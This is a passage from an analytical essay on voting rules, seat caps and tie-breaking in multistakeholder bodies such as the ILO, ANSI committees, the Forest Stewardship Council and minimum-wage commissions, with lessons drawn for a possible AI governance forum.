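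The text already reflected most of the disagreements. The Straits Times' *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at UN labour organisation* reported that the United States, India and Bangladesh wanted countries to be able to apply the convention flexibly, and that a union official warned that the exclusions it allows could leave some workers out. The Nation's *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders* reported that the head of the International Organisation of Employers (IOE) welcomed each country's freedom under the convention to decide who counts as an employee. Voting weights may well have influenced these concessions, since negotiators know who could outvote whom, but a lopsided final count can't show how much.

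The British argument about legislatures has held up less well. Boockmann estimates that a member state has a 17% chance of ratifying a given convention within ten years and a 25% chance within 25 years. Governments often vote for conventions that their countries then don't ratify. Giving governments half the votes clearly did not guarantee texts that legislatures would accept, though equal votes might have produced even fewer ratifications.

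### Individual votes and group discipline

The delegates began forming blocs before the first Conference opened. Employers met in Washington on 28 October 1919, a day early, and the workers soon organised themselves through their international union federation. Each group chose its own candidates for committees and moved joint amendments to the convention on working hours. Butler, who was the Conference's secretary-general and later directed the ILO, wrote in *The First International Labour Conference, 1919* that the treaty's drafters had probably not foreseen this. He acknowledged complaints that group discipline stifled individual opinions, but believed agreement would have been far harder to reach without groups that could negotiate with each other.

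Delegates could still vote differently from the rest of their group. At the same Conference, a South African employer, Mr Gemmill, moved a resolution disapproving of the first Governing Body because 20 of its 24 members came from Europe. It passed by 44 votes to 39. Worker delegates from Guatemala, India, Japan, Peru and South Africa voted for it, while most other worker delegates abstained. The delegates divided mainly by continent, so a calculation based on three blocs would have missed this split.

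An individual vote is worth less when someone with power over the delegate can see it. The ILO publishes the final votes on conventions name by name. In the late 1970s, its Conference introduced secret ballots to protect worker and employer delegates from pressure by their own governments, which was common in authoritarian states. But the rules didn't allow a secret ballot on anything that needs a two-thirds majority, so the votes on conventions stayed public. From 1960 to 1989, no delegate from an Eastern bloc country voted against a convention.

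Publishing votes also lets union members check how their delegate voted. An AI forum would face this trade-off if it gave a worker seat to a developer's employee, because managers could read the record as easily as colleagues could. Secret ballots on sensitive questions might be worth the loss of accountability for that seat, but they are harder to justify for officials of large unions or trade associations, who have less to fear.

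### How the ILO divides votes today

The Governing Body has grown but kept its 2:1:1 ratio of government, employer and worker members. It began with 12 government members, 6 employers and 6 workers. An amendment that took effect in 1934 raised the numbers to 16, 8 and 8, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chapter I.—Organisation (Art. 387 to 399)*. It now has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers, according to the IOE's *Key documents*. Ten of the government seats belong permanently to states of "chief industrial importance", including China, India and the United States. The Governing Body also has 66 deputy members, who, as Louis notes, have no vote.

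Most decisions of the Governing Body need a simple majority, which is 29 votes if all 56 members vote. Governments hold 28 votes, so together they can block any decision but cannot pass one alone. Employers and workers also hold 28 votes between them and are in the same position if they vote together. Members settle most matters by consensus, but they vote on important political questions such as who becomes Director-General.

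In the committees that negotiate the text of conventions, by contrast, the Conference weights votes so that governments, employers and workers have equal strength however many members each group has (Boockmann, 2000). This system still seems to be in use, since the ILO's *International Labour Conference Guide* (2025) lists "weighting of votes" among the Standing Orders, the Conference's rules of procedure, and names one committee as exempt.

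A committee can give groups of different sizes equal voting power by weighting their members' votes. If it has 60 government members, 20 employers and 30 workers, each government member could have one vote, each employer three and each worker two, so that every group has 60 votes. A group can then send as many people as it likes without gaining votes, which could suit an AI forum where companies can afford more staff than consumer groups can.

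Committees decide by simple majority, so the formula rejected in 1919 now applies at the drafting stage. If all the employers oppose an amendment and all the workers support it, the workers need just over half of the government votes. In the final vote of the full Conference, they need five-sixths. A text that barely passes in committee could therefore fail in the final vote, which gives the majority a reason to compromise early.

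The drafting stage deserves at least as much attention as the final vote. Boockmann counted 3,026 votes in the 125 committees that worked on the non-maritime conventions and recommendations adopted between 1960 and 1997. A committee on hygiene in shops and offices held 105 of them in 1963. The full Conference rarely reopened what the committees had settled. Between 1973 and 1997, it discussed 74 committee reports on proposed standards and held only 22 votes on them, apart from the final votes.

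A 1987 rule change shows how much the voting threshold matters when the groups have equal votes. In 1983 the Conference gave a committee a draft of a non-binding recommendation on vocational rehabilitation, and the workers moved to turn it into a convention. They lost on a show of hands, demanded a recorded vote and narrowly won. Since 1987, a committee has needed two-thirds of its votes to make such a switch. If the employers all vote against it, the workers now need every government vote instead of just over half, which is the arrangement Vandervelde had warned about.

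Some ILO committees do not weight the groups' votes equally. The General Affairs Committee is exempt from equal weighting and has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers. It handles political questions, such as how to make Myanmar comply with an inquiry's recommendations. The Finance Committee has only government members, one from each country, and decides by a two-thirds majority. Since governments pay the ILO's budget, it seems reasonable to let them examine it first.

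AI developers might use the same reasoning to ask for extra votes on rules that they would have to pay for. They could also borrow the British argument of 1919 and say that a voluntary standard is useless if companies won't follow it. This second argument has some force when no law enforces the standard, but loses it once a regulator can impose the rule. In either case, the companies aren't accountable to the people who would be harmed, whereas democratic governments are at least accountable to their taxpayers.

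### Absences and abstentions

An agreed ratio can change if some members don't turn up. Under the ILO's rules, an employer delegate cannot vote without a worker delegate from the same country, and vice versa. This keeps the two groups equal but increases the governments' share. If six of the 30 countries in the earlier example sent incomplete delegations, governments would hold 60 of 108 votes, or 56%. A small forum could avoid most of this by appointing substitutes. It could also require a member of the larger side to sit out a vote whenever the other side is short.

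Abstaining can block a proposal that would pass if the abstainer voted no. An ILO vote is void if fewer than half of the eligible delegates attending vote yes or no. Suppose 120 eligible delegates attend, 59 vote yes and 61 abstain. The vote is void because only 59 votes count. If one of the abstainers votes no instead, the total reaches 60 and the proposal passes by 59 to 1.

Abstentions don't count towards the quorum, so opponents sometimes do better by abstaining than by voting no. Two recommendations failed for lack of a quorum in the early 1960s, including one on shorter working hours that the Conference adopted a year later. In 1986 the Conference approved a workers' proposal to count abstentions towards the quorum. The change could take effect only after two-thirds of member states ratified it, and the 2025 guide still gives the old rule. A new forum can count everyone present towards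 the quorum.

### When a group can block alone

A group can block a proposal alone if its share of the votes is larger than one minus the share needed to pass. If passing takes at least two-thirds of the votes, a group needs more than one-third to block. Under a 2:1:1 split, governments hold half the votes and can block alone, but employers and workers, with a quarter each, cannot. Under an equal split, no group can block alone because each has exactly one-third. Capping each group's share at one-third would have the same effect.

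If the charter requires *more than* two-thirds of the votes instead of *at least* two-thirds, exactly one-third is enough to block a decision. If the groups have equal votes, each would then have a veto, and governments and workers could never pass anything that employers unanimously opposed. Similarly, governments hold exactly half the votes in the Governing Body, where a majority means more than half, so their votes are enough to block a decision.

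The threshold also determines an alliance's slack, which is its share of the votes minus the share needed to pass a proposal. Raising the threshold reduces slack even before it gives any group a new veto. Take a forum with twelve seats, divided equally among four constituencies that vote as blocs. If a proposal needs eight votes, three constituencies can lose one of their nine votes and still outvote the fourth. If it needs nine, a single dissenter in the three constituencies can defeat it. If it needs ten, each constituency can block it alone.

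## Capping the share of any one group

If proposals need a two-thirds vote, capping each group at one-third of the seats stops any group from blocking a proposal alone, as long as the charter groups members sensibly and everyone votes, neither of which is safe to assume. Existing bodies differ in what they limit. Some cap each category of interest, some balance commercial against non-commercial members or give each group an equal voting chamber, and some limit how many members may share a country or an employer.

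### One-third of a safety committee

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write voluntary national standards. Under its criteria for a balanced voting committee, no interest category should hold more than one-third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority of the seats on one that writes other standards (ANSI, 2025).

ANSI's limit is flexible, because ANSI calls the figures "historical" criteria and its Executive Standards Council can approve a different formula. If a committee exceeds the limit without such approval, the organisation running it must look for members from other groups. ANSI also forbids dominance, which it defines as using superior strength or leverage to deny other views fair consideration, but nobody has to test for it unless an interested party complains in writing.

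The organisation running the committee also defines the categories. It must consider at least producers, users and "general interest". An AI safety committee could have four frontier AI developers as producers, four banks and hospital chains that buy their models as users, and four academics as general interest. Each category would hold one-third of the seats, but no worker or patient would have one. ANSI suggests labour, consumers and the directly affected public as further categories, but only where appropriate. ANSI forbids creating categories to avoid the balance rules, though that motive is hard to prove.

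### Parity on the Partnership on AI's board

Technology companies, civil society groups and universities set up the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, in 2016. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations. The board started with six of each. Google and its sister company DeepMind shared one seat, so owning two AI laboratories didn't give their parent company an extra vote.

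Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*, announced about five years after the founding, is less exact. It promises a "multistakeholder balance" between for-profit directors and those from public-benefit bodies, which include universities and public institutions, on a planned board of 18. Equal numbers would mean nine directors on each side, but someone could also defend ten and eight as a balance. A critic should ask for the text of the bylaws, because "balance", unlike "equal numbers", doesn't give a number to check.

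Parity of this kind protects non-commercial members as a group but doesn't guarantee a seat to any one type of member, so charities, universities and foundations could fill all nine places and leave unions with none. Directors approve the organisation's overall strategy and every new partner, but they do not decide what individual projects recommend. Holding half the board seats therefore gives companies a say over who joins and what the staff work on, but much less over any particular finding.

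### Equal chambers at the Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets standards for responsible forestry, divides its members into economic, social and environmental chambers. Under the FSC's *Statuts* (2025), each chamber has one-third of the votes in the General Assembly, however many members it has. Votes in each chamber are split equally between members from the global North and members from the global South. Within each half, members who are individuals rather than organisations can together hold at most 10% of the votes, which limits what a company could gain by signing up its staff.

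Suppose the northern half of the economic chamber has 200 organisations, the northern half of the social chamber has 20, and neither has individual members. Each half-chamber has one-sixth of the Assembly's votes, so a northern union's vote weighs ten times as much as a northern company's. If a timber company persuades 50 suppliers to join, the economic chamber's share of the votes stays the same, but the suppliers may help the company outvote other businesses within the chamber.

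A motion needs two-thirds of all votes and a simple majority in every chamber, according to the Forest Stewardship Council's *Voting at the GA 2025* (2025). If every environmental and social vote favours a motion but only 49% of economic votes do, it fails despite 83% support overall. Because of the North–South split, the northern companies can defeat a motion with a sixth of the Assembly's votes if they all vote against it, since this denies their chamber a majority.

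Equal weights can't guarantee that a chamber will vote as outsiders expect. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, a campaign group's account of the 2022 assembly in Bali, blames industry for stopping important reforms. But it also describes a motion, long sought by the pulp and paper lobby, to allow certification of plantations that replaced native forest between 1994 and 2020. The environmental chamber could have blocked that motion, but it won large majorities in all three chambers, and many environmental groups supported it more strongly than some economic members did.

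### Limits by country and employer

In August 2025 the United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel to assess research on AI's opportunities and risks. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows no more than two members "of the same nationality or affiliation" and excludes UN employees. The two-member limit is 5% of the seats, the lowest cap among these examples.

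The negotiators reached this wording in stages. A June draft from the United Nations (2025) limited only nationality, so one multinational could have supplied staff of many nationalities. A July draft from the United Nations replaced this with a limit on affiliation, which would have let one country supply staff from many institutions.

The final rule guarantees at least 20 nationalities and, if every member has an affiliation, at least 20 affiliations. But those affiliations could all be AI companies, because the resolution sets no limit for industry as a whole. It also doesn't define "affiliation", so if two laboratories with the same parent count separately, that parent could have four seats. The Partnership on AI's shared seat is a better model for laboratories with the same parent.

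The panel that took office in February 2026 includes academics and people from companies, civil society and the technical community, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists two nominees each from Germany and the United States. A cap limits the result of a selection but not the selector's discretion within that limit, so the ceiling did not settle arguments about how the UN chose the members. The American delegate objected to the selection as "nontransparent", according to the Inquirer, although the Secretary-General said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

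An AI forum could cap industry's total share of seats and allow each corporate group only one. The four biggest developers could still take every industry seat in a twelve-seat forum, so the forum might also reserve one of those seats for a smaller company.

### "Fairly balanced" in American law

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which governs most committees that advise US agencies, requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs, but it sets no numerical cap. The reference to functions has helped agencies in court because they can argue that a narrow task needs a narrow membership.

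President Reagan's survey of government waste, run by a committee of business executives, was an early test. Groups representing people who relied on federal food programmes sued because the committee included nobody like them. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that they could bring the case but ruled against them, since the committee's job was to apply private-sector management skills to cutting costs. Six years later the same court rejected a challenge by consumer groups to a food safety committee that had no consumer advocates, with each of the three judges writing a separate opinion. One thought courts had no standard for judging balance. The other two thought courts did have one, but disagreed about whether the committee met it.

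Courts elsewhere have also disagreed about whether they can hear these cases. In 2008 the federal appeals court for the western states refused to decide whether trade advisory committees needed a public health member, because it found no standard in the law for judging their balance. But a challenge can succeed when the imbalance is extreme. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. The judge still let the commission publish its report, as long as it included a notice of the violation.

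Counting seats would have avoided most of these arguments. But a count doesn't show whether the members of a group share a point of view, which is the standard in the American law. A forum could use both standards by setting a numerical limit that anyone can check and requiring an explanation of why its members represent different views.

### The European Parliament withholds the money

The European Commission consults hundreds of expert groups when it prepares laws and policies. By 2011, members of the European Parliament and campaigners were complaining that large companies dominated many of these groups, and that some members the Commission listed as independent experts worked for industry. Parliament could not appoint anyone to the groups, so it used its power over the budget and put part of their 2012 funding in reserve in the autumn of 2011.

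Parliament released the money in September 2012, after the Commission agreed to act on corporate dominance, stop appointing lobbyists as independent experts, advertise places openly and publish more about the groups. Campaigners soon complained that new groups still favoured business. Parliament withheld money again in autumn 2014, while the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, ran her own inquiry.

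In May 2016 the Commission adopted new rules for all its expert groups. The rules distinguish between people who serve in a personal capacity, people who represent a shared interest, organisations, and public authorities. Members serving in a personal capacity must declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Organisations and people who represent a shared interest must join the EU's register of lobbyists. The Commission must normally advertise places through a public call.

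These changes made it harder for a company lawyer to pass as an independent expert, which is the purpose of the independence test described earlier, but they did much less to prevent one group from dominating. The rules only require the Commission to aim for balance as far as possible, taking account of the group's task and who applied. They set no limit on any one group's share, and Article 67 of the EU's AI Act likewise calls for balance without giving a number. If most applications come from companies, the Commission can cite that to justify giving them most of the seats. Parliament used its power over the budget to secure published declarations and open calls, but it did not secure a cap.

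### Guaranteeing a minimum share

A cap on one group doesn't necessarily give seats to another. If three constituencies each have a one-third cap and every seat is filled, each must hold exactly one-third. With four constituencies under the same cap, three of them can take every seat and leave the fourth with none. A guaranteed minimum prevents this, but it doesn't limit how many seats any other group can take. If three of twelve seats are reserved for workers, industry could take the other nine.

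Forest Stewardship Council's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) includes a motion to create a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples. The FSC's statutes place Indigenous organisations in the economic, social or environmental chamber according to their main purpose, so they have no fixed share of the votes. Forest Stewardship Council's *FSC General Assembly 2025* (2025) does not list the motion among those adopted, and the statutes as amended in the month of the assembly still have three chambers. With four equal chambers, each existing chamber's share of the votes would have fallen from a third to a quarter.

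*Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka, 2024) proposes that potential users and other people affected by an AI project hold a majority of 50% plus one on its governing committee, or 11 seats out of 20. Managers, researchers, developers and other traditional stakeholders would hold the rest.

| Decision | Share of votes required | Votes needed out of 20 | What the 11 affected members can do alone |
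|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the project | More than 33% | 7 | Pause, with four votes to spare |
| Stop it, or settle a major ethical question | More than 50% | 11 | Decide, if all 11 agree |
| Wind it down | More than 66% | 14 | Nothing without three of the nine insiders |

The nine insiders can also order a pause on their own, and in safety-critical circumstances any single member can. Making a pause easier than a permanent shutdown is sensible, since a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken launch. But the majority for affected people is narrow. If one of them is absent, ten remain against nine insiders, and if the threshold still counts all 20 seats, those ten can no longer stop the project alone.

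Hundt and colleagues offer this as one example of how to govern a single research project, and they admit that powerful people in the organisation could override the process. It would be harder to apply to a standing forum. A hospital robot project has identifiable patients and nurses, but a general-purpose model affects groups that may have little in common, so a majority made up of them might seldom vote together. A forum that can't agree on who the affected people are could still adopt the low threshold for a pause.

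### How a forum can obey its cap and still be lopsided

Broad or convenient categories are the easiest way around a cap. Partnership on AI's *The AI Community Must Align on Safety* names the 19 members of an advisory committee on AI policy that the organization announced in 2023, but gives no quota. Four members, or 21%, worked for technology companies (Microsoft, Apple, IBM and Hugging Face), which is well below a one-third cap on the technology industry. Counting Mastercard, a law firm and a consultancy as well brings the commercial share to seven of 19, or 37%, which would break a one-third cap on business. Neither count would show that no member came from a union.

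A category can also hide disagreement among its members. ISHN's *ANSI safety health program standard effort keeps rolling* describes a committee on workplace safety programmes that divided over whether employers should have to pay for safety training. Most large companies already paid, but small ones might not have had the resources. Some business representatives also suspected that safety consultants wanted a standard that would create work for them. Consultants might look neutral in a general-interest category, but they could profit from a rule requiring outside audits, as could firms that hope to audit frontier AI developers.

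An AI forum should publish a roster of each member's category, employer and source of funding for the work, without waiting for a request. ANSI requires committees to release members' names, affiliations and categories on request, and to disclose funding that might affect how they classify a member. When asked about this requirement, ANSI noted that even people who take part as technical experts represent an interest, and that "someone is paying for their participation".

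Trade associations can get around a cap by adding a voice for companies that already have their own seats, or by entering as non-profits. The Frontier Model Forum is legally a non-profit, so a charter that divided seats by tax status could count it as a counterweight to the companies that fund it. The FSC avoids this by placing trade associations in its economic chamber. It also bars them from its international board, though national branches can differ. Timberbiz reported that the Australian and New Zealand branch gave a vacant economic seat on its board to the chief executive of a forest products association, which had recently demanded that the FSC remove some of its directors. To find misclassified associations, a critic needs each organisation's list of members and the share of its income that comes from those members.

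Unfilled seats defeat a cap less visibly, because the charter still shows the intended shares. If a twelve-seat forum counts only the votes cast, four industry members who always vote together have a third of the vote when every member votes, but more than a third when other groups' seats are empty.

| Members voting | Industry's share | What industry can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 33% | Neither pass nor block at two-thirds |
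| 11 | 36% | Block at two-thirds |
| 8 | 50% | Block even at a simple majority |
| 7 | 57% | Pass anything that needs a simple majority |

One empty seat is enough to give industry a veto when a decision needs a two-thirds majority. Comparing a dated list of vacancies with the votes taken during them would show whether empty seats changed any results. The list would also show whether the appointing official fills industry seats much faster than worker seats.

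Members who stop attending have the same effect on the count but are harder to spot, because their names stay on the roster. Companies pay their staff to read drafts and travel to meetings, while a volunteer from a patients' group may give up wages to do the same. ANSI prohibits undue financial barriers and requires committees to let members who miss a recorded vote cast theirs before or after the meeting, though these members still miss the chance to argue their case there. The FSC tries to help members who can't afford to attend, with priority for those from the South, but only as funds allow.

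The FSC's fixed chamber weights offer better protection. If half the social chamber stays away, those who vote still carry the chamber's full third. The Assembly also needs a quorum of more than half the votes in each chamber, so two chambers can't proceed when the third is almost empty. If the quorum fails, a postal or electronic ballot follows, and a second ballot needs no quorum. This stops a chamber from blocking a motion by not voting, but it allows a few voters to exercise a third of the Assembly's power. Proxies bring a similar risk, since one member may vote on behalf of up to five organisations and any number of individuals.

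Attendance records should show who came to each meeting, including drafting-group meetings, and who voted in person or by proxy. A forum could check its cap against each group's average share of the votes cast over a year, as well as its share of the seats in the charter. If public-interest members hold a third of the seats but cast a fifth of the votes, the forum should first ask how much time and money attending takes them.

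### Whether caps exclude expertise

Knowledge of frontier AI is concentrated in a few companies, and a cap on industry seats may exclude some of it. The Frontier Model Forum had six members in mid-2025. If a twelve-seat safety forum limited industry to four seats, at least two of those companies would have none, and one of them might have just discovered the failure the forum most needed to understand. If the other eight seats went to people who can't follow a technical evaluation, their votes would count equally and the rules would be worse.

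Supporters of caps usually reply that limiting votes need not limit evidence. ANSI's one-third criterion applies to the voting committee, while any materially interested party can comment on a draft, receive a written answer to an objection and appeal on procedural grounds. The FSC's board can appoint technical advisers who attend its meetings without a vote. An AI forum could invite all six companies to explain how they test their models and still give them four votes between them, since good evidence should persuade members who don't work for the company presenting it.

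This reply is mostly right, but it assumes companies will be as open without a vote as with one. A developer might share confidential test results with a forum it helps run, but send only a public relations statement to one that merely invites it to speak. This matters little where a regulator can demand the information, but a voluntary forum may have to bargain for it, and votes are one of the few things it can offer.

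The supply of qualified outsiders also matters. The UN's call attracted more than 2,600 applicants from over 140 countries for 40 places, which shows wide interest but not how many applicants could judge a frontier model's safety tests. Some narrow subjects may have only a dozen specialists, most of them in industry. For those subjects, a forum could allow approved exceptions, as ANSI does, but on tighter terms: a published reason, a fixed end date, and no extra industry votes on the final text.

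## Adding independent members and settling deadlocks

If two opposed groups have equal votes, neither can outvote the other, but any question that divides them along group lines ends in a tie. A tied proposal normally fails, which favours whichever group prefers the existing rule. In an AI forum split evenly between developers and workers, a tied vote on requiring developers to report safety incidents would leave them free not to.

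A charter can send tied questions to someone outside the forum, such as a minister or a regulator. That guarantees an answer, but a side that expects a sympathetic minister has little reason to bargain. The bodies that set or recommend minimum wages in Britain, Germany and California instead give employers and workers equal seats and add members who belong to neither side. The ILO set up a separate committee of experts, and a dispute over that committee's reading of one treaty eventually reached the International Court of Justice.

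### How neutral votes become decisive

Suppose a body has three employers, three workers and one independent member, and decides by simple majority. A proposal needs four of the seven votes, so when the two sides disagree, the independent member decides the outcome with 14% of the votes. If the body has three independents instead, a proposal needs five of nine votes, and a side must win over two of the independents.

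The Banzhaf index measures voting power by how often a vote is decisive. If employers and workers each vote as a bloc of three and there is one independent, any two of the three parties can pass a proposal. Each party therefore has a third of the power, even though the independent has only one vote.

With three independents, each is decisive only when the other yes votes total exactly four, from one bloc and one other independent. This happens in four combinations, while each bloc is decisive in eight. The total is 28 decisive votes, 16 for the two blocs and 12 for the three independents.

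| | 3-3-1 | 3-3-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to pass | 4 of 7 | 5 of 9 |
| Independents' share of the votes | 14% | 33% |
| Independents' share of the power | 33% | 43% (14% each) |
| Independents a side must win over | The only one | Two of three |
| Same threshold, one independent seat empty | A side needs a defector from the other | A side needs both remaining independents, or a defector |

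Much of this power passes to whoever appoints the independents, and adding more of them doesn't reduce it. Suppose a minister picks people who each side with employers on 60% of contested questions. One such independent gives employers 60% of those decisions, and three, each deciding separately, give them a majority about 65% of the time, because a larger group averages out individual differences but not a shared leaning. Three seats offer better protection if each has a different appointer, for instance a minister, a legislature and a scientific academy.

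In both examples, employers and workers together have six votes, so the independents lose their influence when the two sides agree. The same happens to the public-interest member in the five-seat forum described earlier.

### Britain's Low Pay Commission

The Low Pay Commission advises the British government on minimum wage rates. It has three commissioners from employer backgrounds, three from worker backgrounds and three independents, one of whom is the chair, according to its *LPC 2021 uprating report*. The independents could decide every dispute, but the commissioners have agreed on their recommendations unanimously every year since 1998, according to the commission's *The National Minimum Wage in 2026* (2026).

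The independents' votes probably contribute to this record even though they don't have to be counted. If one side rejects a reasonable compromise, the other can join the independents and outvote it by 6 to 3, so each side is usually safer accepting a little less than it wanted. The commission also only advises, and a minister could dismiss a divided report more easily than one signed by both union and business members. The Low Pay Commission (2026) reported that all the members agreed again in October 2025, and the government accepted their recommendations the following month.

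Governments have also made agreement easier by deciding the hardest question themselves, which was how high the adult rate should eventually go. From 2015 ministers set targets for that rate, and the commission followed them instead of weighing higher pay against the risk to jobs, according to Cominetti (2026) in *It’s good to be flexible*, a report for the British think tank the Resolution Foundation. The target was first 60% of median hourly pay and later two-thirds. Commissioners could still argue over forecasts and the rates for younger workers.

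The unanimous reports since 2015 are rather weak evidence that a 3-3-3 body can settle a serious conflict, because commissioners had a target to follow. The earlier reports are better evidence, since commissioners had to weigh pay against jobs without one.

In 2026 the commission had more freedom again. Worker representatives described households that were cutting back on food and heating, while some business groups wanted a rise below inflation. On 23 October the commission recommended a 3.9% rise for every age group, which takes the adult rate to £13.21 in April 2027. It had estimated that reaching two-thirds of median pay would take £13.44. The government accepted the advice in full five days later, according to International Business Times UK's *UK Government Plans Minimum Wage Increases* (2026). Cominetti thought the decision sensible and noted that official forecasters expected inflation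 of 3.6% that spring, so the lowest-paid would still get a small rise in real terms.

An AI forum might find this record harder to match. Two sides that want wage rises of 3% and 6% can settle on a figure in between. Whether a developer may release a particular model looks more like a yes-or-no question, though a forum can often make room for compromise by attaching conditions, such as a smaller initial release or an outside audit within three months. A government that wanted the forum to agree could also follow the British ministers' example by setting the target first, in this case an acceptable level of risk, and then asking the forum how to reach it.

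### Germany's single chair

Germany's Minimum Wage Commission has three employer members, three union members and a chair, plus two academics who advise without voting. Under the Minimum Wage Act, the chair must abstain in the first vote. If there is no majority, the chair proposes a compromise, and votes only if the members can't agree on that either.

In June 2023, the employers and unions on Germany's Minimum Wage Commission failed to agree. The chair, Christiane Schönefeld, and the employers outvoted all three union members and raised the minimum wage from €12 to €12.41 for 2024 and €12.82 for 2025. The unions had wanted at least €13.50. Without the chair's vote, the commission would have made no decision that summer, which would have been worse for low-paid workers than the 41-cent raise. But that one vote also meant the unions lost completely on a question that mattered a great deal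 to them.

Two years later, in June 2025, the commission unanimously set rates of €13.90 for 2026 and €14.60 for 2027. The first increase was 8.4%, compared with 3.4% for the first increase in the 2023 decision. The seats and the voting rule had not changed, so they can't explain why the commission was divided in 2023 but unanimous in 2025.

Political conditions outside the commission probably explain more. Early in 2025 the commission had adopted 60% of median full-time pay as a guideline, similar to the target British ministers had given their commission. The new governing parties had also said that €15 was attainable in 2026. Employers had reason to take this seriously, because in 2022 parliament had bypassed the commission and raised the minimum wage to €12 by statute. A low figure passed by one vote might have led parliament to do the same.

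A chair who always splits the difference would give both sides a reason to open with extreme demands. Some labour arbitrators avoid this by choosing one side's final offer unchanged, so an unreasonable offer will probably lose. An AI forum could use that method for questions with a numerical answer, such as how many days a developer has to report an incident. It would work badly for a long technical standard, where each side's draft might contain both good and dangerous clauses.

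The German law also limits the government's control over the deciding vote. The national employer and union federations jointly propose a chair, whom the government appoints. If they can't agree, each side proposes its own candidate, and the two alternate as chair after every decision. A side therefore gains little by refusing every joint candidate, since the other side's candidate will chair half of the decisions. Alternation would also keep the chair occupied, which proved very important in California.

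### California's empty chair

A political compromise in 2023 created California's Fast Food Council, which can raise pay and develop working standards for employees of fast food chains with at least 60 locations nationwide. The California Labor Code's *Section 1475* (2024) gives it nine voting members. The fast food industry, franchisees or restaurant owners, employees, and employees' advocates have two seats each. The ninth seat goes to a member of the public who has had no income from the industry or any labour organisation for two years, a rule much like the independence test suggested earlier for AI forums.

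Any standard needs at least five votes, so the public member decides whenever business and labour split 4 to 4. CalMatters (2024), a news organisation that covers California politics, expected this could happen regularly. It didn't happen in the first year, because the council made no policy decisions. The public member, a former state Senate staffer named Nick Hardeman, told CalMatters (2025) that "it is hard to come to decisions" and that he and his colleagues had spent the time hiring staff and laying the groundwork.

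In February 2025 a subcommittee put a cost-of-living raise on the next full meeting's agenda, for discussion only. Hardeman left in May for another state post, and the meeting never took place, according to Restaurant Business' *California's fast food council has fallen dormant*. A year later the council still had not met, and the state labour agency confirmed to CalMatters (2026) that meetings were on hold. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Fast Food Council* (2026) still listed the chair as vacant in June 2026. By then the post had been empty for more than a fifth of the council's intended life, which ends at the start of 2029.

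One resignation could do this because the law makes the public member responsible for chairing the council, convening it, and naming the person who takes over when the chair is absent. With the seat empty, nobody had a clear duty to call a meeting. The law requires a public meeting or hearing at least every six months but, as CalMatters noted, does not specify who should enforce this. Even if the other eight members had met, each side would have had four votes and needed five.

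The vacancy hurt workers more than employers. The council can't replace a standard with a less protective one, so almost any new standard would cost employers money, whereas the vacancy costs them nothing. The council can raise the $20 minimum wage each year by at most 3.5% or the rate of inflation, whichever is lower. A 3.5% raise would be worth 70 cents an hour, or about $1,400 a year to someone who works 2,000 hours. The limit applies to each annual increase, so the council probably couldn't make up for a missed year with a larger raise later.

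Some employers still wanted the council to meet. Rich Reinis, a former franchise owner who sits on the business side, wanted it to discuss wildfires and immigration enforcement and to commission a study of how the $20 wage had affected prices and jobs. He also asked how the staff could write the three-yearly performance review without any meetings to report on. But another restaurant owner had welcomed the council's slow pace in 2025, and it was workers who went to the governor's office in April 2026 to ask for a chair. They brought a 96-page book describing more than 100 complaints.

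The governor appoints seven of the nine members (the chair, four business members and two employee members) and can remove any of them at will. A governor could in principle secure a particular result by appointing five people who would vote for it. Leaving one seat empty is less conspicuous, and it stopped the council altogether. Governor Newsom's office would not tell CalMatters when, or whether, he planned to fill the seat, and neither business nor labour could end the delay.

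A vacancy would do less damage if the charter let any four members call a meeting and passed the power of appointment to someone else, perhaps a senior judge, after 60 days. The charter could also name a deputy chair who meets the same independence test. A deputy from business or labour would be a poor substitute because, under California's five-vote rule, taking the chair would give that member no extra vote and the ties would remain.

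### A separate committee of experts

A separate committee of neutral members can reach a conclusion without waiting for industry and labour to agree. The ILO has had such a body, the Committee of Experts, since 1926. The Governing Body appoints its 20 members as individuals, according to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026). The experts read each government's reports on how it applies the conventions it has ratified, along with information from unions and employers' associations, and publish an "observation" when they find a serious problem.

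The experts make the legal assessment, and their observations then go to the Conference's Committee on Standards, in which governments, employers and workers all take part. The committee decides which governments to confront, discusses their cases and reports to the full Conference. This division of labour depends on the three constituencies accepting the experts' findings as a starting point, which employers openly refused to do in 2012.

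The dispute concerned Convention 87, a 1948 treaty on the freedom to form unions and employers' associations. Article 3 gives these groups the right to organise their "activities" and draw up programmes, but the convention never mentions strikes. In 1952 another ILO committee called the right to strike an essential part of trade union rights, without tying it to Convention 87. The experts suggested in 1959 that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention, and by 1992 they had concluded that Article 3 covered strikes.

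From 1989, employers on the Committee on Standards questioned the emerging interpretation and the experts' authority to interpret the convention. Workers defended the experts on both points. The committee kept functioning for more than two decades despite the disagreement.

That changed at the Conference of 2012. The experts had just published a survey of the ILO's most important conventions, including Convention 87. The employers called its comments on strikes illegitimate and refused to discuss any case that involved the convention or a right to strike. The employers' and workers' groups then couldn't agree on which cases to take up, so the committee examined none that year, not even those unrelated to strikes.

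The following year the employers asked for a statement in the experts' reports that the experts' views were not legally binding and that the ILO's tripartite bodies had not approved them. They argued that the ILO's constitution gives the International Court of Justice the power to interpret conventions. The committee could resume its work on other violations only by leaving the right to strike out of its conclusions on Convention 87 cases, which it did from 2012 on.

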